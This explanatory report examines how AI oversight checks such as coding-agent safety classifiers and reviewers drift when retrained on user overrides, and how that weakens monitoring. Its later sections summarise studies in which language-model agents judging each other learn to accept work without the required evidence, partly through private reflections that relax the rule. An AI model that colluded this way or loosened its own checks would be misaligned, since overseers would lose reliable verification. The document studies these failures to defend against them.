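# Retraining oversight checks on corrections from deployment: mechanisms, risks and evidence

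## How generators, checks and corrections form a loop

Many AI systems pair a generator with a check. The generator produces an output, such as an answer, a piece of code or a computer command. The check, a second automated system, judges that output and passes or blocks it. Research papers call the check a verifier, guardrail, safety classifier or reviewing agent, depending on the setting. Users sometimes correct the check by allowing something it blocked or complaining about something it passed. Developers can log these corrections and use them to train the next version of the check, the generator or both. This training can make the check more accurate, but it can also weaken the check without anyone noticing. The outcome depends a good deal on where the corrections come from and which parts learn from them.

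### A coding agent and its check

A coding agent is a language model that carries out programming tasks on its own by reading files, editing them and running commands on the user's machine. Most of those commands are harmless, but a few can delete a database or publish a password. Developers at first had users approve risky commands by hand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate, which suggests that many people approve by reflex. In August 2026 Anthropic made a classifier the default in place of these approval prompts on the individual and team plans of Claude Code, its coding agent. The classifier is also a language model. It reads mainly the user's messages and the agent's commands, and decides whether to allow or block each command.

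OpenAI and Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, ship similar checks. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's check blocks about 4% of the actions that reach it. OpenAI's reason for using a separate reviewer applies to all three products. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that developers optimise the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

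This section's running example comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a parallel version of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The classifier blocks a command like this because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

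If the user did mean the shared ones, they can override the block. An override is a human decision that reverses the check's verdict, usually by letting through what it blocked. According to Anthropic's settings guide, a Claude Code user can open a list of recently denied actions and mark one for retry, or state in the next message exactly what they want done.

A check can stop a harmless output (a false block) or let a harmful one pass (a miss). Anthropic's classifier had a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real commands from employees' sessions. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real "overeager" actions, where the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic drew these 52 test cases from human objections, using sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged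 it afterwards.

A miss report is a person's report to the developer that the check passed something it should have blocked. An override pushes a check towards leniency, while a miss report pushes it towards strictness. Overrides, miss reports, edits to the output, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings all count as corrections if the developer uses them as training labels.

### How a label changes a model

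A model of this kind is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A label is the answer the developer treats as right for one example. Training runs the example through the model, compares the score with the label, and adjusts each weight slightly to bring the score closer to the label.

For the simplest sort of classifier, logistic regression, the arithmetic fits on one line. The model adds up weighted features of the input and converts the total into a risk score $p$ between 0 and 1. If the label $y$ is 1 for "block" and 0 for "allow", each weight changes by

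$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y - p)\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the example and $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose that the check gave the branch deletion a risk of 0.9 and the user overrode the block. Then $y - p$ is −0.9, and the weight on every feature present in that command goes down: deletion, shared server, selection by pattern. The next deletion on a shared server gets a lower risk score, even in another project where nobody asked for it. Language models have billions of weights and no such tidy list of features, but there too a label on one case moves the verdict on cases that resemble it. Developers train models precisely to get this spread. It also means that a single wrong label can cause more than a single wrong verdict.

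Some checks return a graded score instead of a yes or no. The most common is the reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. Developers use it to train the generator. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the reward model as a way to reduce direct human input, since people cannot rate every output that training produces. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the procedure into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

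The preferences usually come in pairs. If a person preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for the prompt $x$, training adjusts the reward model $r$ to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability that people prefer $y_w$. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.69. A lead of two points for the preferred answer gives 0.88 and a penalty of 0.13, so training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other. A programmer who rewrites the agent's code before saving it can supply such a pair without intending to, with the rewritten version as the winner.

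A model works best on inputs that resemble its training data. Distribution shift occurs when the inputs in real use come to differ from that data. Attackers cause some of this shift. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes people rewriting a forbidden request in classical Chinese, so that a familiar harm no longer resembles any attack in the guardrail's training set. Shift also occurs when a new kind of harmful request, such as one for help with gambling, arrives in ordinary wording.

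The generator is another source of shift. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation pushes a generator towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score stops tracking quality. Users are a third source. Cursor's engineers can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating the programmer is much harder, which they give as a reason to train on real interactions.

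### Once round the loop

In the branch deletion example, the developer could retrain the check on overrides. The agent proposes the command, the check blocks it, and the user overrides the block. The software logs the command, the conversation before it, the check's verdict and the user's decision, which becomes the label "allow". Hours or weeks later, the developer collects the logs, trains a new version of the check, runs it on test cases and releases it. The new version then judges new commands, and users correct those verdicts in turn.

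The process is a loop because the check's verdicts affect which corrections come in next. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) calls this an "ML model feedback loop", in which an automated decision determines which labelled cases reach the training set. For instance, a bank learns about repayment only from the people it lent to. If every case entered the data regardless of the decision, the system would accumulate examples without this type of loop.

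A check's decisions similarly affect which corrections it receives. A blocked command leads to an override only if the user insists, and a passed command leads to a miss report only if someone notices the harm. If retraining makes the check more lenient, both blocks and overrides become rarer, whether or not the leniency was justified. A falling override rate is therefore weak evidence of improvement. However, Pagan and colleagues found that feedback loops can reduce bias as well as entrench it.

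Companies already run such loops on live products. Cursor trains a new version of its coding model on users' responses as often as every five hours, and the security company Sangfor has updated its commercial guardrail mainly through a retraining loop since April 2026.

### Which parts retrain

The simplest arrangement involves no retraining. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes one example, the override in the coding agent Codex. The user approves one exact action for one retry, and the reviewer still examines it and can refuse again. Nothing carries over to the next similar command. For users who get too many pointless reviews, the guide recommends changing which actions the agent may take without review, "instead of teaching the reviewer to approve noisy escalations forever". Without retraining, a check can become less accurate as the generator, its users or its attackers change, a problem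 called staleness. It also keeps making the same false blocks. Trębacz and colleagues observed that frequent approval requests drove some users to switch to a mode with no enforced limits, and a check that keeps blocking routine work may well have the same effect.

If only the generator retrains, as in Cursor's loop, the check stays the same while the outputs change. If blocks and corrections lower the generator's reward, training favours whatever avoids them, which may be better work or work with faults that nobody catches. Wang and colleagues write the difference between what developers want and what the evaluator scores as $\Delta = r^{*} - \tilde{r}$, the true objective minus the proxy. A fixed check never closes that gap, and continued training tends to move the generator towards outputs that score well but serve the true objective badly.

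Sangfor's loop retrains only the check. Retraining lets the check adapt to attackers and new kinds of harm, but the check also learns any errors in its corrections. This may lead to check drift, a change in what the check accepts that comes from its own retraining and that nobody decided on. Outsiders can also deliberately supply false corrections. Ming and colleagues say they keep a human confirmation step, even though it slows the loop somewhat, partly because it makes the loop hard to poison.

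In the remaining arrangement, the generator and the check both retrain from the same log. This is an ordinary extension of reward-model training, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* presents it as an improvement in which the updated generator and additional human feedback refine the reward model over repeated rounds. The risk is that one wrong label can affect both parts. If the user was wrong to override the block on the branch deletion, that label makes the generator more likely to delete branches in bulk and the check more likely to allow it. If the check does allow the next bulk deletion, the user has no block to override, so no override enters the log.

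Wang and colleagues argue that a generator and a check that keep adapting to each other often develop the same blind spots instead of removing them. They call this co-adaptation. Here the term means that the two parts agree more while independent measures of quality fall, and it doesn't imply intent. To detect it, a developer needs independent labels, which are judgements from a source that neither the generator nor the check can influence. Using a common log for both parts also weakens OpenAI's case for a separate reviewer, since both now adapt to the same signals.

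### Three ways to change a check

Developers can act on a correction in several ways, which differ in how widely the change applies and how easy it is to inspect.

New weights have the broadest effect. They change verdicts on cases that nobody labelled, and the developer can find out which ones only by running the new version on examples.

Moving the threshold is cruder. Pagan and colleagues describe the usual decision rule, which is to act if and only if a score reaches a fixed cut-off. Suppose a check blocks any command with a risk score of 0.5 or more. Users keep overriding its blocks on a harmless command that scores 0.6, so the developer raises the cut-off to 0.65. A harmful command that scores 0.62 now passes too, even though none of the corrections involved it. Unless the scores themselves improve, reducing false blocks this way increases misses. Anthropic reports a similar trade-off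 from adding a second, slower round of reasoning rather than moving a cut-off. The fast first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary commands and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. With the second stage added, false blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%.

The third way is to store a rule or an exception without changing the model. A Claude Code user can list a company's servers as trusted, or write an exception in plain language. After several blocks, the software may offer to help through a dialog titled "Teach auto mode about your environment?". No exception or stated intent overrides the rules in the strictest category, which by default covers sending private data outside. Anthropic warns in its guide that, below that category, an individual developer's exception can lift a block that the organisation set.

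Corrections can also be turned into rules automatically. Cursor's Bugbot, which looks for bugs in proposed code changes, derives candidate rules from downvotes, programmers' replies and human comments on bugs it missed. According to Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Bugbot tests candidates against incoming changes, activates those that gather support and can disable an active rule that gets consistently bad reactions. Users have turned the feature on in more than 110,000 code repositories, and it has produced over 44,000 rules.

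Stored rules have an advantage over new weights because anyone can read and delete them. But a narrowly worded rule does little against new forms of attack, which Ming and colleagues point out match none of the accumulated rules, and a broad one can let actions bypass the check. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing permissions for shell commands, many of which were broad enough to allow any Python program. Claude Code sets aside the broadest permissions while the classifier is running, because the commands they allow would otherwise never reach the classifier.

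### Stale checks and faulty corrections

Leaving a check unchanged also carries risks. Before Sangfor automated its updates, staff took between a few days and a couple of weeks to prepare the guardrail for each new threat. They handled three or four threats a month, while new attack variants appeared daily. The test set used to evaluate a check can also become outdated. Gomes and McPeak had built one that included 6,122 labelled actions from internal use, and they had to relabel or rebuild it whenever they changed the categories of behaviour that the classifier should recognise. Otherwise they would have been grading the current check against an outdated policy.

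Retraining on corrections helps a check handle new cases, since the people who use a system are often the first to encounter them. But the check also learns the errors in their corrections. Users override blocks to get on with their work, often without seeing the consequences elsewhere, and careful and careless overrides have the same label in the log. Developers can wait for better labels, but that keeps the old check in place for longer. If they retrain every few hours instead, they have little time to find out which corrections were sound.

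## What a human override records and what it leaves out

The log shows that a user overrode the check, but not why or how closely they looked, so the entry alone doesn't establish that they judged the check to be wrong.

### One label for different reasons

Suppose three users each override a block on a bulk branch deletion. The first has gone through the list and found every branch obsolete. The second knows that some of the branches matter but accepts the loss because a colleague has copies. The third is late for a meeting and hasn't read the command. The developer receives the label "allow" from all three, although only the first user established that the deletion was harmless.

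Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they answer a coding agent's permission requests, then surveyed 115 respondents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because the answers were self-reported. One interviewee recalled having three hours to deliver a piece of work and reading none of the generated code. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeatedly clicking "allow" is not in itself evidence that the user wants the software to decide the same way in future.

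Even an attentive user may not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Approving the routine-looking command `python3 setup.py`, for instance, authorises whatever code the script contains. Training on such approvals means labelling a command "allow" when the same text may be harmless in one project and destructive in another.

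Rejections are no clearer. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 353 rejected pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers accept or decline) from coding agents. They found that 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, 31.2% came from the project's workflow, such as duplicate or superseded changes, and 33.1% had no visible reason. A developer who used these rejections as labels for bad code would be wrong or guessing about two-thirds of the time.

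Medicine has faced this problem for longer, because prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and lets them override the warnings. AHRQ PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011), a notice from a US government health agency, summarises a 2007 study in which 53% of prescribers gave no clinical justification for overriding critical alerts. Those overrides may still have been right, since a prescriber may have had a good reason and chosen not to type it. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) found high override rates but no consistent measure of alert fatigue, so even in medicine researchers cannot easily tell whether a doctor overrode a warning from tiredness or judgement.

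### Outputs that nobody labels

Because users can override only what the check blocked, most of its misses stay unlabelled. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a label, so the labelled cases are not a random sample. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* and illustrated it with bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would miss the hearing only if the judge releases them. Medical researchers had already studied a closely related problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. If doctors confirm a disease only in the patients they select for a definitive test, estimates of diagnostic accuracy can be wrong.

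D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while consulting for a company that made very small loans. Repayment records could show whether a new model was right to be stricter than the human loan officers, but not whether it was right to be more lenient.

When a check passes a command, the command runs and has consequences, but unlike in a bail court, no one has the job of recording them. Payment fraud is a closer parallel. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that a bank's investigators have time to examine only a small number of the payments its system flags. For the rest, the bank depends on customers to report charges they didn't make, perhaps days later, and some customers rarely read their statements.

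*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) puts the problem into a formula for an AI system in which one component decides which actions to run and then learns from the results. How often an action appears in the training data depends on how often it comes up, multiplied by the chance that the component lets it run. The equivalent for overrides has one more factor:

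$$p_{\text{log}}(x) \propto p(x)\,b(x)\,o(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often the generator proposes action $x$, $b(x)$ is the probability that the check blocks it, and $o(x)$ is the probability that a user overrides the block. Suppose an agent proposes two kinds of dangerous command 1,000 times each, and the check blocks 90% of one kind and 5% of the other. Users can respond to 900 blocks of the kind the check mostly catches, but to only 50 of the kind it mostly misses. If $b(x)$ is zero, $x$ never appears among the overrides, however attentive the users are.

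People may also very rarely have the chance to override a check. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use with a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can act without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the coding agent found a safer route by itself. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, so a person had a decision to make in only three cases. Any actions that should have been stopped but weren't would be among the approved and sandboxed ones, which no person was asked to review.

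The gap affects testing as well as training. A developer can use logged overrides to check whether a new check removes the old one's false blocks, but can learn almost nothing from them about whether it stops harm that the old one let through.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Selective labels would matter less if the labels that do arrive were reliable. Anthropic tested people's approval decisions in a coding study published in August 2026, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran even if approved.

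The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). The classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved in 800 cases, and the tester refused one that the classifier allowed in only six. By subtraction, 110 dangerous commands got past both. A tester reviewing only the commands that the classifier allowed would therefore have caught six of the 116 it missed.

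Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who met it after answering 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, in which repeated requests wear down people's attention until they approve without really looking. However, each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two rates compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

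*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses two imaginary guards to explain why sending a reviewer more requests can reduce safety. One guard asks about five actions, and the reviewer reads each request carefully. The other asks about hundreds. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the reviewer is clicking automatically, and a malicious action deep in the queue goes through. Fatigue also makes approvals less reliable as labels, but if the log doesn't account for it, the three-hundredth approval of the day carries the same weight as the third.

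The 13.6% figure calls for caution. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it sells the classifier as part of Claude Code. The testers were not working in their own codebases, so they had little to lose and were less able to tell what a normal command looked like. But knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful than usual, and the commands were clearly dangerous, unlike the ambiguous branch deletion. In its earlier engineering post, Anthropic conceded that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action by hand.

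Data from real working sessions show a similar pattern. Anthropic used a model to re-grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database. The figure was 2.4% among sessions under the classifier. Differences between the users or tasks in each mode may explain part of the gap.

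The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is harder to interpret, since a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless. The comparison with plans is more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. People can reject a plan for reasons other than danger, such as a design they dislike, but a rate that high suggests that they read the plans.

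People also did far better than 13.6% in a different setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who decided on every action from a plain-language description blocked 59.6% of this overreach. Their results varied by action. Of the 34, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The stakes were mostly lower than in Anthropic's test, and 18 prompts leave less time for fatigue, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer can't assume one human catch rate for every kind of override.

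### From one approval to a standing rule

An approval covers one action at one moment. Many users turn it into a permanent exception by clicking "don't ask again" or writing an allow-rule, which lets every matching command run without a prompt. Nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users have written allow-rules for shell commands, and these rules are mostly very broad. Anthropic says 5% of users allow any shell command outright. Another 43% have rules covering a whole language interpreter, such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can itself run shell commands. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

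OpenAI found the same habit in its internal traffic. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed the agent to launch another copy of itself with the safeguards off. Always-allow choices relieve fatigue, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that they "silently widen the trusted surface". They also prevent corrections, because a command that skips the check produces no verdict for users to override.

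Writing rules in advance, with time to think, may not solve this. Yan had 35 of the participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the agent was about to act. When the agent asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% among participants who decided everything case by case. Participants in the group with rules had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

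A check can similarly assume that one approval covers the next action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered it. The user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" without mentioning a force-push, which can overwrite shared history, or had approved a similar action earlier. Training on overrides could teach the check to infer consent in this way.

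### What 1,000 blocks would yield

Suppose a check blocks 1,000 actions, 900 harmless and 100 dangerous. Reviewers override the blocks on all 900 harmless actions and, at the rate in Anthropic's study, on 86 of the dangerous ones. The developer labels every overridden action "allow" and every other action "block". Of the 1,000 labels, 914 (91%) are right, but 86 of the 100 labels on dangerous actions are wrong.

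Labelling everything "allow" without consulting anyone would be 90% accurate, so the reviewers' 91% is only a slight improvement, amounting to 14 more correct labels. A block that stands produces no correction, so if the developer trains only on overrides, the training set loses those 14 labels and consists of 986 examples all labelled "allow". Fatigue also barely changes the overall accuracy, which is 91.7% with the early-session catch rate of 17% and 90.5% with the later rate of 5%.

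The example assumes that people override blocks as readily as they approve prompts, which Anthropic's study did not test. A block is a warning, and reversing one in Claude Code takes more effort than clicking "approve". Blocks are also rarer than prompts, so people may tire of them less. These differences should make overrides more careful than approvals. But the people who make the effort to override are also likely to be those who most want the action to go ahead.

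The reviewers and the mix of blocks vary in the table below. Yan's participants were more cautious overall. Those who decided on every action also refused about 6% of the actions the task required.

| Catch rates and mix of blocks | Harmless blocks overridden | Dangerous blocks overridden | Labels right overall | Labels wrong on dangerous cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, 100 of 1,000 blocks dangerous | 900 of 900 | 86 of 100 | 91% | 86% |
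| Yan's participants, 100 of 1,000 blocks dangerous | 847 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 91% | 40% |
| Anthropic's testers, 500 of 1,000 blocks dangerous | 500 of 500 | 432 of 500 | 57% | 86% |

With 100 dangerous blocks, both groups of reviewers label with the same overall accuracy, although one group gets more than twice as many dangerous cases wrong. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether overrides are safe to train on. The case with 500 dangerous blocks implies that overrides become less reliable as labels when a check improves, because fewer of its blocks are false and so a larger share of the blocks that people reverse were correct.

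### Local knowledge

Overrides can still contain information that the developer has no other way to get. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, point out that whether an action is acceptable often depends on local privacy norms, company policies and users' expectations, which designers can't fully list before release. For example, people in an office can share information for routine coordination, but they shouldn't share a client's insurance details with someone who doesn't need them. A check with one general rule about sharing will either block the first or allow the second, and the people in the office are well placed to notice. Kim and colleagues add that users' reports of such errors are sparse and noisy, since users disagree, misattribute failures and report preferences as safety concerns.

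People also check some requests more carefully than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. These are self-reports, and Anthropic's testers did much worse in practice. But the 39% rejection rate for plans and the wide spread in Yan's results come from actual decisions, and they suggest that an override of an unusual, plainly described action is a more useful label than another click on a routine command.

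Experienced users may shift their attention rather than lose it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports from Anthropic's usage data that experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data more cautiously, saying that these users don't intervene much more often. Interruptions are useful as corrections because users can interrupt an action that the check passed.

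Even a well-informed override can mislead a model in training if the data omit the fact that justified it. D'Amour calls such unrecorded factors in human decisions "intangibles". A user who overrides the check on the branch deletion may know that the project ended last week. Unless they said so in the conversation, nothing in the training example marks the deletion as an exception. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* studies the same combination of problems in predicting acute heart conditions from electrocardiograms, where it matters both which patients receive a confirmed diagnosis and how much information about that diagnosis the electrocardiogram contains. Developers could ask users to give a reason with each override, although more than half of the prescribers in the 2007 study gave no clinical reason.

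## How learning from overrides weakens a check

Retraining on overrides makes a check more lenient, while retraining on miss reports makes it stricter. Miss reports are usually much harder to obtain, so a developer who retrains on both tends to give the check labels that mostly favour leniency.

### Why the corrections lean one way

When the check blocks a branch deletion, the user is already there, wants the command to run and can override the block in seconds. If the check allows a deletion it should have blocked, someone has to notice that the branch is missing, work out that an agent deleted it, realise that a check should have stopped it and tell the developer. That person may be a colleague who has never used the agent, and reporting the miss won't restore the branch.

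Repeated retraining compounds the imbalance. Once overrides have lowered the risk score of bulk deletions, the check stops blocking some of these deletions, and only a miss report could raise the score again. If none arrives, the next round of training starts from the lower score, and overrides of slightly riskier commands lower it further.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that learns from users' permission decisions to predict whether a user would grant an agent access to data. Its high-confidence predictions were 94.4% accurate. The paper's user study also found that people give agents more access than the agents need. If accuracy means agreement with the user, a prediction that copies an over-generous permission counts as correct.

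### A toy model of the drift

A small model, which is an illustration and not a measurement, shows where this process ends. It counts only dangerous actions. Let $b$ be the share of them that the check blocks, $o$ the share of those blocks that users override, and $r$ the share of misses that people report. Each retraining changes $b$ by

$$\Delta b = \eta\,[\,r(1-b) - o\,b\,]$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The term $r(1-b)$ is the share of dangerous actions that produce a miss report, and $ob$ is the share that produce an override. The check stops changing when the two are equal, which happens at

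$$b^{*} = \frac{r}{r+o}$$

In a pessimistic case, users override dangerous blocks at the rate Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands ($o = 0.864$) and report one miss in 20 ($r = 0.05$). The check eventually blocks 0.05/0.914, or about 5%, of dangerous actions. If users override a tenth of dangerous blocks and report half of all misses, it eventually blocks 83%.

The result doesn't depend on the starting value of $b$, and $\eta$ affects only the speed, so starting with a better check or retraining more gently delays the decline but doesn't change where it ends. With $o$ at 0.864, the check would settle at only 54% even if people reported every miss. To hold it at 89%, the share that Anthropic's classifier blocked in the same study, people would have to report misses about eight times as readily as they override dangerous blocks.

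The table follows the pessimistic case from that 89%, with $\eta = 0.1$. All figures are per 1,000 dangerous actions.

| Retraining rounds | Blocked at first | Overrides | Miss reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 890 | 769 | 6 |
| 5 | 572 | 494 | 21 |
| 10 | 375 | 324 | 31 |
| 20 | 178 | 153 | 41 |
| Settled | 55 | 47 | 47 |

Overrides fall by 94% while the check gets steadily worse, and once it settles, it fails to block 945 of every 1,000 dangerous actions. A developer who tracks overrides per 1,000 actions would see a product that annoys its users less every week. The settled state may look even better, because complaints about strictness and leniency are then equal, as they might be for a well-balanced check.

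Real values of $o$ and $r$ would change between rounds, so the 5% is not a forecast. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* found that users become less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes mistakes, so visible damage should lower $o$ and slow the drift. Developers can also mix the original labelled cases into each round, which pulls the check back towards its starting point. However, the model leaves out harmless actions, which could speed the drift. Users are right to override blocks on these, but each such label also lowers the score of dangerous commands that look similar.

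Making each lesson narrower can limit that spread. Yan suggests that when a user repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the system could, with the user's confirmation, adopt a rule allowing messages to that recipient alone. Messages to anyone new would still need approval. Discarding overrides would be risky, because users who get too many false blocks can turn the check off. In data published before the classifier became the default, Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

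### Feedback that grades the outcome

A check can also loosen when all its feedback is accurate, if that feedback grades verdicts by their outcomes regardless of the evidence available at the time. Suppose a check blocks a bulk branch deletion, the user overrides it, and nobody misses the branches. In hindsight the block looks like a mistake, although the check could not have determined whether the branches held unfinished work.

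*Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied this kind of feedback in a game between two language-model agents. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the game's incentives and trained a model to resist them. In each of the game's ten episodes, both agents solve their own task, such as analysing a piece of code, and then judge each other's answer, so each is both a generator and a check. An agent may accept the other's work only if it has received the complete log of the other's tool calls. The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but an agent can send only about 1,000 characters over five rounds of short messages. The complete log never fits, so the agents must always reject under this rule.

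After the verdicts, each agent earns 10 points if it judged the other's answer correctly and another 10 if the other judged its answer correctly. It also gets feedback in words on whether its verdict was right, then writes a private reflection that stays in its memory for later episodes.

The other agent's work is correct in 87% of episodes, so an agent that obeys the rule usually learns that it was wrong to reject the work. Across ten models, agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of complete ten-episode games. Shi and colleagues call this collusion, although the agents need not intend to deceive.

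This result occurs because accepting without evidence scores higher on average than rejecting whenever the other agent is right more than half the time. If the agent is right with probability $p$, accepting earns an average of $10p$ points for that verdict and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$. At $p = 0.87$, that is 8.7 points against 1.3.

### Why a penalty for harm is hard to set

A developer could keep grading by outcome but add a penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose an agent without evidence earns $+1$ for accepting correct work and $-(1+\lambda)$ for accepting faulty work, where $\lambda$ is the extra penalty. Rejecting earns $-1$ if the work was correct and $+1$ if it was faulty. The average rewards are

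$$\text{accept: } p - (1-p)(1+\lambda) \qquad\qquad \text{reject: } (1-p) - p$$

Accepting has the higher average when $2p > (1-p)(2+\lambda)$. Solving for $p$ gives the threshold

$$p^{*} = \frac{2+\lambda}{4+\lambda}$$

above which blind acceptance pays. Solving for the penalty instead shows that $\lambda$ must exceed $(4p-2)/(1-p)$ to make rejection worthwhile. At $p = 0.87$ that is 1.48/0.13, or about 11. At $p = 0.99$ it is 1.96/0.01, which is 196. The required penalty grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, so a penalty that works today becomes too small when the generator improves.

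A penalty of 196 could be reasonable, because losing a production database can be hundreds of times worse than an unnecessary block. To set the penalty, though, the developer would need to know both how severe the harm would be and the generator's accuracy, $p$. Luo and colleagues point out that $p$ varies between tasks and models and shifts during training. With a very large penalty, a few rare failures also dominate the training signal.

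Accepting everything makes the agents right 87% of the time, but a developer would get the same 87% with no check at all. A check is useful only if its verdicts differ between good and bad work. The untrained model in Luo and colleagues' experiments rejected just 25% of faulty work, even counting games in which the log could be sent.

### Drift in memory

In Shi and colleagues' game, the agents changed through their memory, mostly through their private reflections, while their weights stayed fixed. In the published games, 98 of 100 agents running Qwen3.6 wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule before they first accepted without the log. Among agents still rejecting, 63.8% accepted in the next episode after writing such a reflection, compared with 11.4% after any other reflection.

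Luo and colleagues followed the same process in their own run of the model. The chance that the agent would give in was 30% after one rejection that the feedback marked as wrong, and 83% after three. After the game rewarded an agent for accepting without the log, the agent did so again in the next episode 98% of the time. Better task performance did not prevent collusion. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks of the ten models but colluded in 82% of episodes, while the much smaller Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14%.

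A check that can read its own notes or the results of past verdicts may therefore loosen even if the developer never retrains it. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested how such a habit might be undone, using three models and a version of the game with two rounds of messages instead of five. Cahyono saved 15 games per model at the point where the pair had twice accepted each other's work without the log, then resumed each game with one thing changed.

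Ending the reward had little effect on two of the models. Even after a notice that points were no longer available, pairs running GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite colluded in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes. Deducting 10 points for every acceptance without the log left the rates at 66%, 100% and 98%. Under that penalty, rejecting scores more points than accepting unless the other agent is always right, so the agents were no longer just following the incentive, though they had only four episodes to adjust. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every game, but erasing only part of the memory, such as the private reflections, usually did not.

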